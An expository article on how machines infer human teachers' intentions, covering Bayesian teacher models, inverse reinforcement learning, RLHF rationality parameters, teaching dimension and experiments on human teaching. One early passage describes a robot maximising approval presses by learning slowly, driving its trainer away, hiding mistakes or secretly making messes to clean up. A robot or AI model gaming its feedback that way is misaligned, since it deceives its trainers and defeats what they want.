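# Inverse social learning: how a machine can infer what its human teachers intend

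## What a learner can infer from how its data were produced

Inverse social learning means inferring the goals, beliefs and habits of the people who produced some data, and using those inferences to decide what to learn from it. The learner is usually a machine, such as a robot that watches its owner tidy a kitchen or a language model that people train with sample answers and ratings. The teacher is anyone whose demonstrations, labels, ratings, corrections or text the machine learns from, whether or not that person means to teach. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) use "teacher" just as broadly in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, where someone who presses a button to start a toy is a teacher if an onlooker learns from it that the button starts the toy.

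A learner can infer a lot or almost nothing from the same observation, depending on who produced it and why. In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank imagine a Paris resident looking for the city's best coffee, far from home. The resident sees three people buy coffee, each at a different café. The first is a tourist, who probably chose at random. The second, Véronique, is from the resident's neighbourhood and may have crossed the city for this coffee, or may just have been in a hurry. The third, Madeleine, is also a neighbour, and she catches the resident's eye and nods at her cup. The purchases look much the same, but Madeleine's nod is a message to the resident, so her café is the best choice unless her taste in coffee is poor.

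Machines now learn from people on a very large scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that human judgements enter every stage of the training meant to make AI systems behave as people want, from curating data to auditing the finished system. It considers the cognitive and social properties of those judgements badly under-examined.

### The teacher model

The standard way to describe learning from evidence is Bayesian. A hypothesis is a candidate answer to whatever the learner wants to know. The prior is the probability the learner gives that hypothesis before seeing any data, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing exactly those data if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the posterior, the learner's new degree of belief:

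P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is the hypothesis, d is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner is considering.

Specifying the likelihood requires an assumption about how the data were produced. When a person produced them, this assumption is a teacher model, which gives the probability that the teacher would produce each piece of data, given what the teacher wants or knows. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) argue in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* that most theories of learning specify how the learner updates but not where the examples come from, which amounts to assuming that the examples arrive more or less at random.

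What a learner can infer from a randomly chosen example depends on what the speaker chose it from. Suppose a room holds a hundred objects, of which twenty are animals and four of those are cats. A speaker applies an unfamiliar word to one of the cats, and the learner must work out whether it means "cat" or "animal". Under weak sampling, the speaker picks an object at random from the whole room and labels it truthfully. The chance of picking that cat is 1/100 under either meaning, so the example doesn't favour either one. Under strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from only the objects the word applies to. The chance is then 1/4 if the word means "cat" and 1/20 if it means "animal", so a single example favours "cat" by five to one, and three independent examples, all cats, favour it by 125 to one.

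A pedagogical teacher tries to help the learner by choosing data for their effect on what the learner will believe. A pedagogical learner assumes that its teacher does this, whereas a literal learner assumes that nobody chose the data to inform it, either because the examples were random or because the demonstrator was only doing the task.

People seem to draw such distinctions readily. *Sampling assumptions*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which every participant saw three blue circles called "wugs". Participants were much more likely to restrict the word to blue circles when a teacher had picked all three than when a child, who presumably didn't know the word, had picked two of them.

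### What a button press means

*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) surveys machines designed to infer what a person would like them to do. Its central idea is that every learning algorithm, even one that uses no probabilities, is built on an interpretation of the teacher, whether or not its designer wrote one down.

Suppose a robot's trainer has one button for approval and another for disapproval, and the robot's program maximises approvals minus disapprovals. The designer has already decided what a press means, even though the design looks neutral. If the trainer approves more often than not and stops pressing once the robot has learned the job, the robot can collect more approvals by learning slowly. If the trainer mostly disapproves, the robot scores best by becoming so unpleasant to work with that the trainer leaves. The robot can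 also raise its score by hiding mistakes, or by secretly making a mess in order to clean it up.

A designer who would count these tricks as successes wanted a machine that collects approvals. Otherwise, the designer wanted a machine that does what the trainer wants, and has misread the presses. Cederborg instead reads a press as the trainer's comment on the robot's choice of action. A grumpy trainer is then a rich source of information about what not to do, and the robot has no reason to drive anyone away.

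A robot that copies its teacher can learn the wrong thing. For example, a teacher may eat sweets in front of the television but not want the robot to do the same. A robot that copies the teacher's actions will eat sweets. A robot that assumes the teacher intends the predictable result of the behaviour makes a worse mistake, since it may conclude that the goal is to damage teeth and look for a more efficient way to do it. Modelling the teacher as pursuing a clear goal with a little random error doesn't help, because the teacher wasn't trying and failing to do something else.

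Cederborg concedes that no interpretation anyone can implement will describe a real person correctly. But some are more wrong than others, and designers can compare them because the machine has a definite purpose. This seems right. If every teacher model is wrong, designers have reason both to build better ones and to worry about a learner that relies heavily on the one it has.

### One walk on the pavement

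Milli and Dragan (2019) give a small example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. A robot must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, and it starts with a probability of 1/2 that walking on the grass is too. It then watches a person who knows the rule walk to a destination.

Start with a literal human, who only wants to get there. If grass is allowed, she takes the grass or the pavement with probability 1/2 each. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. The robot sees her take the pavement. For "not allowed", prior times likelihood is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. For "allowed" it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Rescaling gives

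P(not allowed | pavement) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Each further walk on the pavement halves the weight of "allowed" again. Two walks bring the literal learner to 4/5, three to 8/9, and n walks to 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1). It needs five walks to pass 95% and seven to pass 99%. (One walk across the grass would settle the matter the other way immediately, since she never does that when it is forbidden.)

Now suppose the person knows that the robot is watching and wants it to learn the rule. If grass were allowed she would always walk on it, because a walk on the pavement would leave the robot guessing. The likelihood of pavement under "allowed" drops from 1/2 to zero, and the sum becomes

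P(not allowed | pavement) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 0) = 1.

A pedagogical learner is certain after one walk, while a literal learner would never become completely certain, however many walks it saw. The pedagogical robot can treat what the teacher did not do as evidence only because it has a model of what she would have done. In principle, the robot and teacher could keep reasoning about each other's reasoning indefinitely, but one round is enough here.

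The pedagogical learner's certainty comes entirely from its model of the teacher, and it is unjustified if the human was in fact literal. Three quarters of a literal human's first walks are on the pavement, and in a third of those cases the grass was allowed. After seeing such a walk, the pedagogical learner is certain that the grass is forbidden, and it is wrong one time in three. The literal learner would make the same guess but give it a probability of 2/3, which matches how often the guess is right, and its remaining uncertainty gives it a reason to keep watching or to ask.

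The problem gets worse if she walks across the lawn the next day. The pedagogical learner has given "allowed" a probability of zero, and the walk is impossible under "not allowed", so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. No further evidence can fix this.

The opposite mistake does less harm. A literal learner with a pedagogical human assigns probability 2/3 to something it could have been sure of, and wastes some walks, but its best guess is still correct. Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry extends beyond the lawn example.

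A sensible designer would have the robot allow some chance, say 10%, that the person is literal. The likelihood of pavement under "allowed" is then 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so after one walk on the pavement the robot is 1/1.05, or about 95%, sure that the grass is forbidden. The literal learner needs five walks to become that sure. A later walk on the grass also no longer makes the calculation fail. But someone has to choose the 10%, and if the person really is literal, 95% is still far too confident.

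A gap between the assumed teacher model and the real teacher is called misspecification. A learner is sample-efficient if it needs few examples to reach a given accuracy, and robust if it still learns well when the teacher errs, differs from the model, or acts in changed circumstances. The pedagogical learner on the lawn gained sample efficiency but lost robustness. It is harder to say whether that trade-off is unavoidable.

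### Inferring what an imperfect person wants

Few real tasks involve only two hypotheses. A machine learning to drive or answer questions needs a richer way to represent what its teacher wants, usually a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

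A learner that knows the goal can do better than its teacher. Cederborg gives the example of someone throwing a basketball at a hoop and mostly missing. A learner that copied the throws exactly would reproduce the misses, but one that had worked out the goal can try to score.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because people do not behave optimally, and because infinitely many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including the useless one that gives every outcome the same number. An algorithm must therefore assume how behaviour relates to reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model, which is another name for a teacher model.

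One common choice is the Boltzmann choice rule, on which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reasonable argument for the Boltzmann rule. It models a person who settles for good enough, so that the average choice falls short of the best by some fixed amount. The rule follows if the modeller assumes only this shortfall about how the person chooses.

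The robot's inference then depends heavily on β. Suppose, in the lawn example, that walking on forbidden grass reduces the person's reward by 2 points, and that the two routes are equally good if grass is allowed. With β = 1, she breaks the rule about 12% of the time. A robot that uses the correct β and sees her on the grass once still gives "not allowed" a 19% probability. If the robot wrongly assumes β = 3, it predicts that she will break the rule only about once in 400 walks, and the same observation reduces the probability of "not allowed" to 0.5%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that a learner does better to infer β from the data.

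The rule also cannot account for errors that most people share, whatever the value of β, because it always treats the more popular option as the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, relies on this rule. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns scores that would explain their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The assumed chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that practitioners typically fix β at one value for everyone. They use the Linda problem to show what goes wrong. After reading a description of a politically active woman, most people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable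 than "bank teller", although it cannot be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hiring more raters would only give the reward model more evidence for the wrong answer.

Horter and colleagues let β vary instead. A language model estimates how likely each judgement is to reflect a known bias, and β falls towards zero as that estimate rises. When simulated raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained the ordinary way. The improvement is limited because a β near zero makes the learner ignore a biased judgement but doesn't let it work out what the person would have said on reflection.

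Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared inferring a reward from demonstrations with copying the same demonstrations, using a small language model. Their method scores each answer on eight properties, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and learns a reward from the combinations that distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. With 500 demonstrations, the model trained on the inferred reward beat the original model in 64.6% of the comparisons that had a winner, and the model trained to copy the demonstrations beat it in 57.9%. With 4,000 demonstrations, copying did better, at 79.0% to 72.1%. Copying first and then training on the inferred reward did best, at 85.8%.

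There is some evidence that inference helps most when examples are scarce, but it is weak evidence about human teachers, because one language model wrote the demonstrations and another supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Those scores already contain a good deal of information. Training on their plain average, without inferring anything from the 4,000 available demonstrations, reached 72.4%.

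Inverse reinforcement learning in this form is still literal learning, because it assumes the demonstrator is doing the task rather than teaching it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the problem as a two-player game. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to expect teaching.

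### Other names, and what to ask of the evidence

"Inverse social learning" is not an established name. Psychologists mostly write about "pedagogical learning" or "pedagogical reasoning". Researchers who start from language prefer "pragmatic inference", because listeners consider why a speaker chose these words over others, and some roboticists also use "pragmatic". Gweon and her co-authors use "inferential social learning", a wider idea that includes ignorant and deceitful teachers. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is now often called "assistance games". These terms overlap a great deal, and the same learner can be called "pedagogic" in one paper and "pragmatic" in another.

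Gweon and colleagues hold that a teacher's helpful choice of data can significantly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. It did in the lawn example, but that example has only two hypotheses and a teacher who never makes mistakes. It doesn't show how many examples a model of the teacher saves when there are thousands of hypotheses and the teacher is a tired person filling in a rating form, or whether a learner with a wrong model of that person ends up worse off than if it had taken the data literally.

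## How many examples a helpful teacher can save in theory

In the lawn example, one round of reasoning gave certainty because the person always chose the most informative walk. Most teachers choose less sharply than that, and a learner that allows for this has to reason further. Shafto and colleagues describe the general case with a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

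The more strongly data d would lead the learner to believe hypothesis h, the more often a teacher who knows that h is true picks d. The exponent α sets how strongly she favors the better examples. At α = 0 she picks at random among the examples that fit h, and as α grows she comes to pick only the best ones. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would pick d if h were true as the likelihood.

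Each equation takes the other's result as input. Shafto and colleagues start from a simple guess about the teacher, usually that she picks true examples at random, and apply the equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. They set α to 1 throughout, so their teacher picks examples in direct proportion to the learner's resulting belief.

### The lawn, round by round

Take the literal walker as the starting guess, so that one walk on the pavement gives "not allowed" a probability of 2/3, as before.

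Now the teacher takes that learner into account. If grass is allowed, a walk on the grass would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and a walk on the pavement would give it a belief of 1/3. With α = 1, she chooses each walk in proportion to that belief, so she takes the grass three times in four. Once the learner updates its model of the teacher, it assigns "not allowed" a probability of 4/5 after seeing a single walk on the pavement.

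| Round | Chance she takes the pavement if grass is allowed | Belief in "not allowed" after one pavement walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The pattern continues because the odds on "not allowed" rise by two each round. If the chance in the middle column is 1/m, those odds are m to 1, so "allowed" has probability 1/(m + 1). The teacher then gives grass a weight of 1 and pavement a weight of 1/(m + 1), so her chance of taking the pavement falls to 1/(m + 2). After k rounds the belief in "not allowed" is 2k/(2k + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

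Extra rounds of reasoning are a poor substitute for extra walks. Each new walk doubles a literal learner's odds, while each new round of reasoning adds two to them. The literal learner needs five walks to pass 95% and seven to pass 99%. A learner that reasons about a single walk needs ten rounds to pass 95% and fifty to pass 99%. The reasoning saves four walks in the first case and six in the second, but it requires more computation.

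How fast this goes depends heavily on α. In general, a round takes the odds from m to (m + 1)^α + 1. With α = 2, the odds after the first three rounds are 2, 10 and 122 to 1, so the learner passes 99% in the third. With α = 1/2, they level off at 3 to 1, and the learner never gets above 75%. For any α below 1, more rounds can't bring the learner to certainty. The number of walks saved therefore depends on how sharply this particular person chooses, which the learner can't work out by reasoning further.

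### Random examples, questions and teachers

The lawn example has only two hypotheses. Suppose instead that a dial has 10,000 settings, and every setting at or above a hidden threshold overheats a motor. The learner has to find the threshold.

It could learn from random settings, each labelled "fine" or "too hot". The usual way to count these examples is the "probably approximately correct" framework, which *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) compares with learning from a teacher. It gives the number of random examples needed to make the learner's error small with high probability. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the learner gets at most 1% of settings wrong. A learner that takes the lowest setting it has seen overheat as the threshold will fail only if none of its examples fell in the 100 settings from the true threshold upwards. The probability of missing all 100 in n draws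 is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299.

A learner that chooses its own questions does much better. It asks about the middle setting, rules out half the dial, and repeats with the half that remains. It finds the exact threshold in fourteen questions. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples: the highest setting that is fine and the lowest that is too hot.

The same comparison works for a rectangle hidden on a board of 100 by 100 points. Each random point comes with a label, "inside" or "outside", and the learner guesses the smallest rectangle around the inside points. The guess can be wrong along any of the four sides. If each side is allowed a quarter of the error, about 1,750 random points are guaranteed to be enough, though the learner probably needs only about half that many. A questioner that already has one inside point can find all four sides by halving, in at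 most 28 questions. Finding that first point may be the hard part, since guessing at random takes about a hundred tries if the rectangle covers 1% of the board.

A teacher can identify a rectangle with six points. Two opposite corners rule out every smaller rectangle, and one point just outside each side rules out every larger one.

These figures for the teacher are teaching dimensions. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) defines a teaching set as labelled examples that fit the intended concept and no other concept in the class. A concept's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set. For a whole class, theorists use either the average or the largest teaching dimension among its concepts.

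The definition assumes a literal learner, which only rules out concepts that contradict the labels. A pedagogical learner can learn from fewer examples. In the rectangle example, which Shafto and colleagues work through, a learner that expects the teacher to mark opposite corners will infer the tightest rectangle around two inside points, and a teacher who expects that inference will mark opposite corners. The four outside points are then unnecessary. People asked to teach rectangles mostly do mark opposite corners. Similarly, for the dial, the teacher only needs to show the lowest setting that is too hot.

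| How the learner gets its examples | Threshold on the dial | Rectangle on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws (99% accuracy, 95% confidence) | about 300 | about 1,750 |
| Its own questions (exact) | 14 | 28, after one inside point |
| Helpful teacher, literal learner (exact) | 2 | 6 |
| Helpful teacher, pedagogical learner (exact) | 1 | 2 |

Most of the saving here comes from having a helpful teacher, which also benefits a literal learner. Modelling the teacher's intentions reduces the number of examples needed to learn the rectangle from six to two, which is useful but small compared with the drop from 1,750 to six.

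Modelling the teacher saves far more examples when the lesson is that something is absent. Suppose at most one of a hundred switches is faulty. To teach a literal learner that none is, the teacher must show all hundred working. A pedagogical learner needs to see only one working switch, because a teacher who knew of a fault would have shown the faulty one. In the extreme case of the lawn, one walk on the pavement was enough for the pedagogical learner to infer "not allowed". Such a walk fits both rules, so no number of them would teach this to a literal learner, and the teaching dimension of "not allowed" is infinite.

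### When teacher and learner share a code

If the aim is only to use few examples, the teacher and learner can easily cheat by agreeing beforehand on a list that pairs each threshold with its own setting of the dial, chosen arbitrarily. Setting 7 might stand for a threshold of 4,512. The teacher can then convey any threshold with one example, and the learner needn't look at the label. Theorists call this collusion, or a coding trick, and it doesn't help a learner whose teacher hasn't seen the list.

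Neural networks readily collude when one is trained as a teacher and the other as its student. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) point out in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* that such a pair can settle on any code that works, so a picture of a giraffe could stand for "dog". When they trained a pair on rectangles, the student learned each rectangle from two points, but the points had no clear relation to the rectangle.

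Milli and colleagues list four restrictions that theorists have proposed, and each blocks a different kind of code:

- Goldman and Mathias require the student to reach the same answer from any larger set of true examples that includes the teacher's. This blocks codes in which the exact selection, or the number of examples, carries the message.
- Zilles and co-authors require the method to work however the concepts and examples are ordered. This blocks codes that match item 7 on one list to item 7 on another.
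- Ott and Stephan require the student to learn the concepts even after certain computable transformations of them. This blocks codes that fit only the original collection.
- Angluin and Kriķis give the teacher and student incompatible sets of hypotheses. This blocks codes that rely on a shared list, since there isn't one.

Most of the theory uses Goldman and Mathias's condition. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) describes it in terms of a learner whose guess must not change when the data give that guess even more support. Suppose two concepts both fit all the examples the teacher would use for either one. Shown all those examples together, the learner would have to guess both concepts, which is impossible. So under this condition, for any two concepts, at least one example from their two teaching sets must fit only one of them.

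A scheme that meets this requirement is called no-clash teaching, and *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) proves that no scheme satisfying Goldman and Mathias's condition can use fewer examples. The corner method meets the requirement, so by this standard it reduces the number of examples from six to two through real teaching and not through a code. If two rectangles each contained the other's corners, each would contain the other, and they would be the same rectangle.

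The standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the concepts in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 and need at most 1 example under no-clash teaching, while rectangles have a VC dimension of 4 and need at most 2. It is natural to expect that a class that is easy to learn from random examples is also easy to teach, but nobody knows whether the no-clash number can ever exceed the VC dimension, as Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) explain in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. They prove that it doesn't, and that two examples are always enough, for one family in which each concept is a point in a network together with its neighbours, and the network can be drawn without crossing lines.

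Other teaching schemes can require more examples than the VC dimension. In recursive teaching, the teacher starts with the concepts that are easiest to teach, removes them, and then needs to distinguish the remaining concepts only from each other. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) cites classes for which the number of examples this requires is at least one and a half times the VC dimension.

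### Where the mutual reasoning ends

In teaching dimension, each example either rules a concept out or doesn't. The recursive equations use probabilities, so success has to be measured differently. Yang and colleagues use the average probability that the learner infers the concept the teacher meant, and call its value at the end of the reasoning the cooperative index. In the lawn example, a literal walker and a literal learner score 2/3, while the pair that reasons to the end scores 1.

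Yang and colleagues write the problem as a table with a row for each possible piece of data and a column for each hypothesis. Suppose all hypotheses start equally likely, the teacher has no prior preference among the data, and α = 1. In each round, the learner rescales every row to add up to one, and the teacher rescales every column the same way. Mathematicians call this Sinkhorn iteration.

For tables with as many rows as columns, Yang and colleagues prove that it leads to perfect communication if and only if there is exactly one way to pair each hypothesis with a different piece of data, using only pairs that are possible. In the lawn example there is one way, because "not allowed" can only go with the pavement, which leaves the grass for "allowed". If both walks were equally likely under both rules, there would be two ways, and the learner would stay at 1/2 forever.

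They also give a threshold example that separates the teacher's contribution from the learner's. There are three possible thresholds, and the teacher can show only one informative example, a setting at or above the threshold. If she chooses the best example, a literal learner infers the right threshold with an average probability of 61%. Mutual reasoning raises this to 100% with the same teacher and examples, because there is exactly one valid way to pair each threshold with a different example.

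Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, prove that the rescaling converges for every table, of any shape, that has no empty row or column. The two equations usually have several solutions, and the starting table determines which one the rescaling reaches. If every walk were possible under every rule, one solution would have people walk on the grass to show that it is forbidden. The ordinary starting guess excludes this solution and ties each example to its ordinary meaning, because a literal walker never walks on forbidden grass.

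A learner that reasons to the end can also become much more confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose the person dislikes wet grass and takes the pavement 90% of the time even when the grass is allowed. A literal learner that sees her on the pavement is only 53% sure that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogical learner that starts from the same facts and reasons to the end becomes certain. Its certainty is justified only if she would overcome her dislike of wet grass to teach.

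Wang and her co-authors prove that the end point changes continuously with the starting table, so a tiny error in the table produces only a small change in the end point, though that change may still be many times the original error. In the ordinary lawn example, if the person has a 1% chance of walking on forbidden grass by mistake, there are now two possible pairings, and the learner's final belief after a walk on the pavement is about 91%, not 100%. For that belief to reach 99%, the chance of a mistake has to fall to one in ten thousand. The learner's remaining doubt in this example is roughly the square root of the chance of a mistake.

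### Teaching as moving probability

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, restate the same reasoning as a problem in optimal transport. The original version of that problem, from the eighteenth century, asks for the cheapest way to move a pile of earth into a new shape. Here the pile is the probability spread over hypotheses, and the teacher has to move it onto pieces of data. Sending hypothesis h to data d costs more when d is a poor way to convey h:

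C(d, h) = −log P_learner(h | d) + the expense of showing d

The best plan P, which gives a probability to each pairing of data and hypothesis, minimises

Σ P(d, h) × C(d, h) − (1/λ) × H(P)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the plan spreads its choices. The plan's totals must also match the prior probabilities of the hypotheses and of the data. A small λ rewards spreading, so the data say little about the hypothesis. A large λ pushes the plan towards the single best pairing.

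This version has an optimal solution, handles any priors, and, when λ = 1, reduces to the rescaling already described. λ resembles α, but it sharpens the table once at the start, while α sharpens the teacher's choice in every round. With the 1% slip on the lawn, λ = 2 gives a final belief of 99%, whereas repeated rounds at α = 2 lead to certainty.

The transport form also shows that many earlier models differ mainly in how many rounds of reasoning they run. Pedagogical reasoning and cooperative inference continue until the numbers settle, while most models from robotics and linguistics stop after a round or two. In simulations with 100-by-100 tables, Wang and colleagues altered 3% of the entries for one side only, so that teacher and learner started from different assumptions. This harmed communication more when the pair stopped after one round than when they reasoned until the numbers settled,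 which is some evidence against the idea that modelling the teacher must trade robustness for efficiency.

Greedy choice makes the teacher-learner pair fragile. The benefit of a large λ shrank as the differences between teacher and learner grew, and if the two disagree about which pairing is best, their plans become completely mismatched as λ increases. A designer can get more from each example by assuming a teacher with a large λ, but the learner then depends on having exactly the same table as the teacher.

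### One example at a time

So far the teacher has delivered the whole lesson at once. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) lets her choose one example at a time, with the learner updating after each. Before each example, both sides rescale the table to fit the learner's current beliefs. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner's belief converges on the truth if every entry in the table is positive, the hypotheses are distinguishable, there are at least as many kinds of data as hypotheses, and the learner didn't rule out the truth at the start.

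They also derive how fast the odds on the truth grow in the long run, and compare it with ordinary Bayesian learning from random examples. Cooperation was faster on average, and its advantage was most reliable in large tables. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster in all 100 million they sampled. In 20-by-20 tables, it also did better after only five examples.

The saving varies a lot with the candidate hypotheses and which of them is true. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 50% of the time, and the teacher picks which tosses to show. The formulas imply that, in the long run, a cooperative teacher and learner need about 28% fewer tosses if the truth is 90%, but save nothing if it is 50%. If the candidates are 60% and 40%, cooperation is about 1% slower than random tosses.

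The coin example also shows that the procedure can produce a teacher who is efficient for the learner she has in mind but misleads another. When the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the teacher begins by showing heads three times in four. As the learner grows more confident, her choices move towards half heads and half tails, because the procedure makes her use every kind of data equally often overall. The cooperative learner expects this and interprets the tosses correctly, but a literal learner would become convinced that the coin was fair.

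Wang, Wang and Shafto tested milder mismatches, in which teacher and learner began with slightly different beliefs or tables. Success fell gradually as the differences grew. In a small navigation task, the cooperative pair needed fewer examples than ordinary Bayesian learners but was somewhat less stable. Most of these stability tests used only three or four hypotheses, so they are weak evidence about larger problems.

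### What the reasoning costs to compute

Each level of the reasoning depends on the level below it. To interpret one example, the learner needs the teacher's probabilities under every hypothesis, and computing those requires the learner's response to every example the teacher might have shown. With ten hypotheses and ten examples, a program that recomputed everything would do about a hundred times as much work at each further level. Storing each level as a table avoids this, so k rounds take k passes through the table.

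But the table soon becomes enormous. The board of 100 by 100 points holds about 25 million rectangles and 50 million pairs of points, so a table with an entry for every combination of rectangle and pair has more than 10¹⁵ entries, and each round has to rescale all of them. When the teacher gives examples one at a time, each choice also leads to a different later table. With 20 kinds of data, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five examples and about 10³⁹ of thirty. Wang, Wang and Shafto calculated the five-example lessons exactly but had to sample the longer ones.

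A program can sometimes take a shortcut. In the lawn example, the entry for taking the pavement when grass is allowed shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. A program that recognises such entries in advance can delete them and get the final answer in one step. But finding the smallest possible lesson is still hard in general. Khazaliya and Kuske show that even in their simple networks, where two examples are always enough, deciding whether one would do is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

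Yuan and Zhu note that work on fully recursive teachers and learners has used only finite and relatively small sets of data and hypotheses. Milli and colleagues avoided the recursion by first training a student network on random examples, then training a teacher network for that fixed student, which amounts to one round of the equations. Their teacher learned to mark points near opposite corners of a rectangle, and further rounds did not make its examples easier to interpret.

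## Experiments on how people teach and learn from teachers

The recursive equations describe an ideal teacher and an ideal learner. Assuming such a teacher helps a machine only if real people teach in roughly that way. Psychologists have tested whether they do, using games small enough for the equations to give exact predictions.

### Marking out a rectangle

Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play the rectangle game on a computer. Eighteen of them began as teachers. For each of 30 rectangles shown on a square board, they clicked on two points to help a learner guess the rectangle, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. Inside points were nearly seven times as dense in the rectangle's corners as elsewhere, and outside points almost all fell close to its edge. Random clicks would have covered the board evenly.

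All 73 students then played the learner. Forty-four of them saw pairs of points and were told that a teacher had picked the points to help them. The other 29 picked two points themselves and asked whether each was inside the rectangle. When both points were inside, the first group tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, and the second group did not. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of believing that a teacher chose the points, because the groups also differed in who picked them. There was also no real teacher, since a program had generated the points shown to the first group.

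Strong sampling, a simpler assumption, could also explain the tight rectangles. A learner who thinks the points were chosen at random from inside the rectangle already has reason to prefer a small rectangle to a large one. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge this, and their second experiment can distinguish between the two explanations.

### Misleading learners about the source

The second experiment used 27 cards, called "widgets", each showing a line between 8 and 22 mm long. Most lines were close to the average of 14.5 mm. Twenty-eight students each picked three cards to teach someone how widget lengths vary. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, a mix that random draws would produce less than a fifth of the time.

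Another 84 people each saw three widgets and rated how likely various new lines were to be widgets. Some saw widgets that a teacher had chosen, and others saw widgets drawn at random. The experimenters told some of the 84 the truth about where their widgets came from and misled the rest.

| Source of the three cards | What the learner heard | How widely the learner generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | "Random" | Most widely |
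| Random draw | "Random" | Second |
| Teacher | "Teacher" | Third |
| Random draw | "Teacher" | Least widely |

The equations predict this order. The statistical tests confirm that the source and the story each had an effect, but they don't compare adjacent rows. Strong sampling can't explain the effect of the story, because the cards show real widgets in both stories.

A teacher would have shown the shortest and longest widgets, so a learner who thinks a teacher chose the cards concludes that much shorter or longer lines aren't widgets. But three random cards span only about 6 mm on average, out of a full range of 14 mm, so a learner who mistakes them for a teacher's choice will think the category is narrower than it is. People therefore seem to face the same risk as the pedagogical robot on the lawn.

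A third experiment, with 86 students, used three made-up variables that could switch each other on. Suppose someone switches on A twice, and B and C come on both times. A might cause both, or A might cause B, which in turn causes C. A teacher who wanted to show the chain from A to B to C would have used the second turn to switch on B, so a learner who trusts the teacher should conclude that A causes both. Students who heard that a teacher had chosen which variables to switch on did favor that explanation. When students taught, their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher.

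Learners matched the equations better if they had taught first. Across the rectangle and switching experiments, students who had taught first showed all seven predicted effects, while those who hadn't showed only four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the full reasoning is too demanding to do on the spot, and that people who have just taught can remember which examples they would have used.

Whether an example is good also depends on what the learner can see. In an older experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught categories whose borderline members were hard to tell apart, and they chose examples well away from the border. The equations also predict this choice if they include the chance that the learner misperceives a borderline case.

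### Showing and doing

Demonstrating a task is harder than picking points, because the demonstrator has to do the task while teaching it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people showing a task with people just doing it. In their main experiment, 60 online workers moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a yellow goal. The analysis covered 58 of them because of recording faults. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which makes eight possible sets of rules. Workers lost 2 points for each step on a dangerous tile.

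Everyone knew which colours were safe. The "Do" group played for points. The "Show" group also heard that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that that person's winnings would count towards the "Show" player's bonus.

The Do group took efficient routes to the goal. The Show group visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when they could have used white ones. Some people went back and forth between safe tiles. On average, the Show group returned to a tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the Do group. The two groups won about the same number of points because there was no penalty for extra steps. People may do less showing when a demonstration is tiring or expensive.

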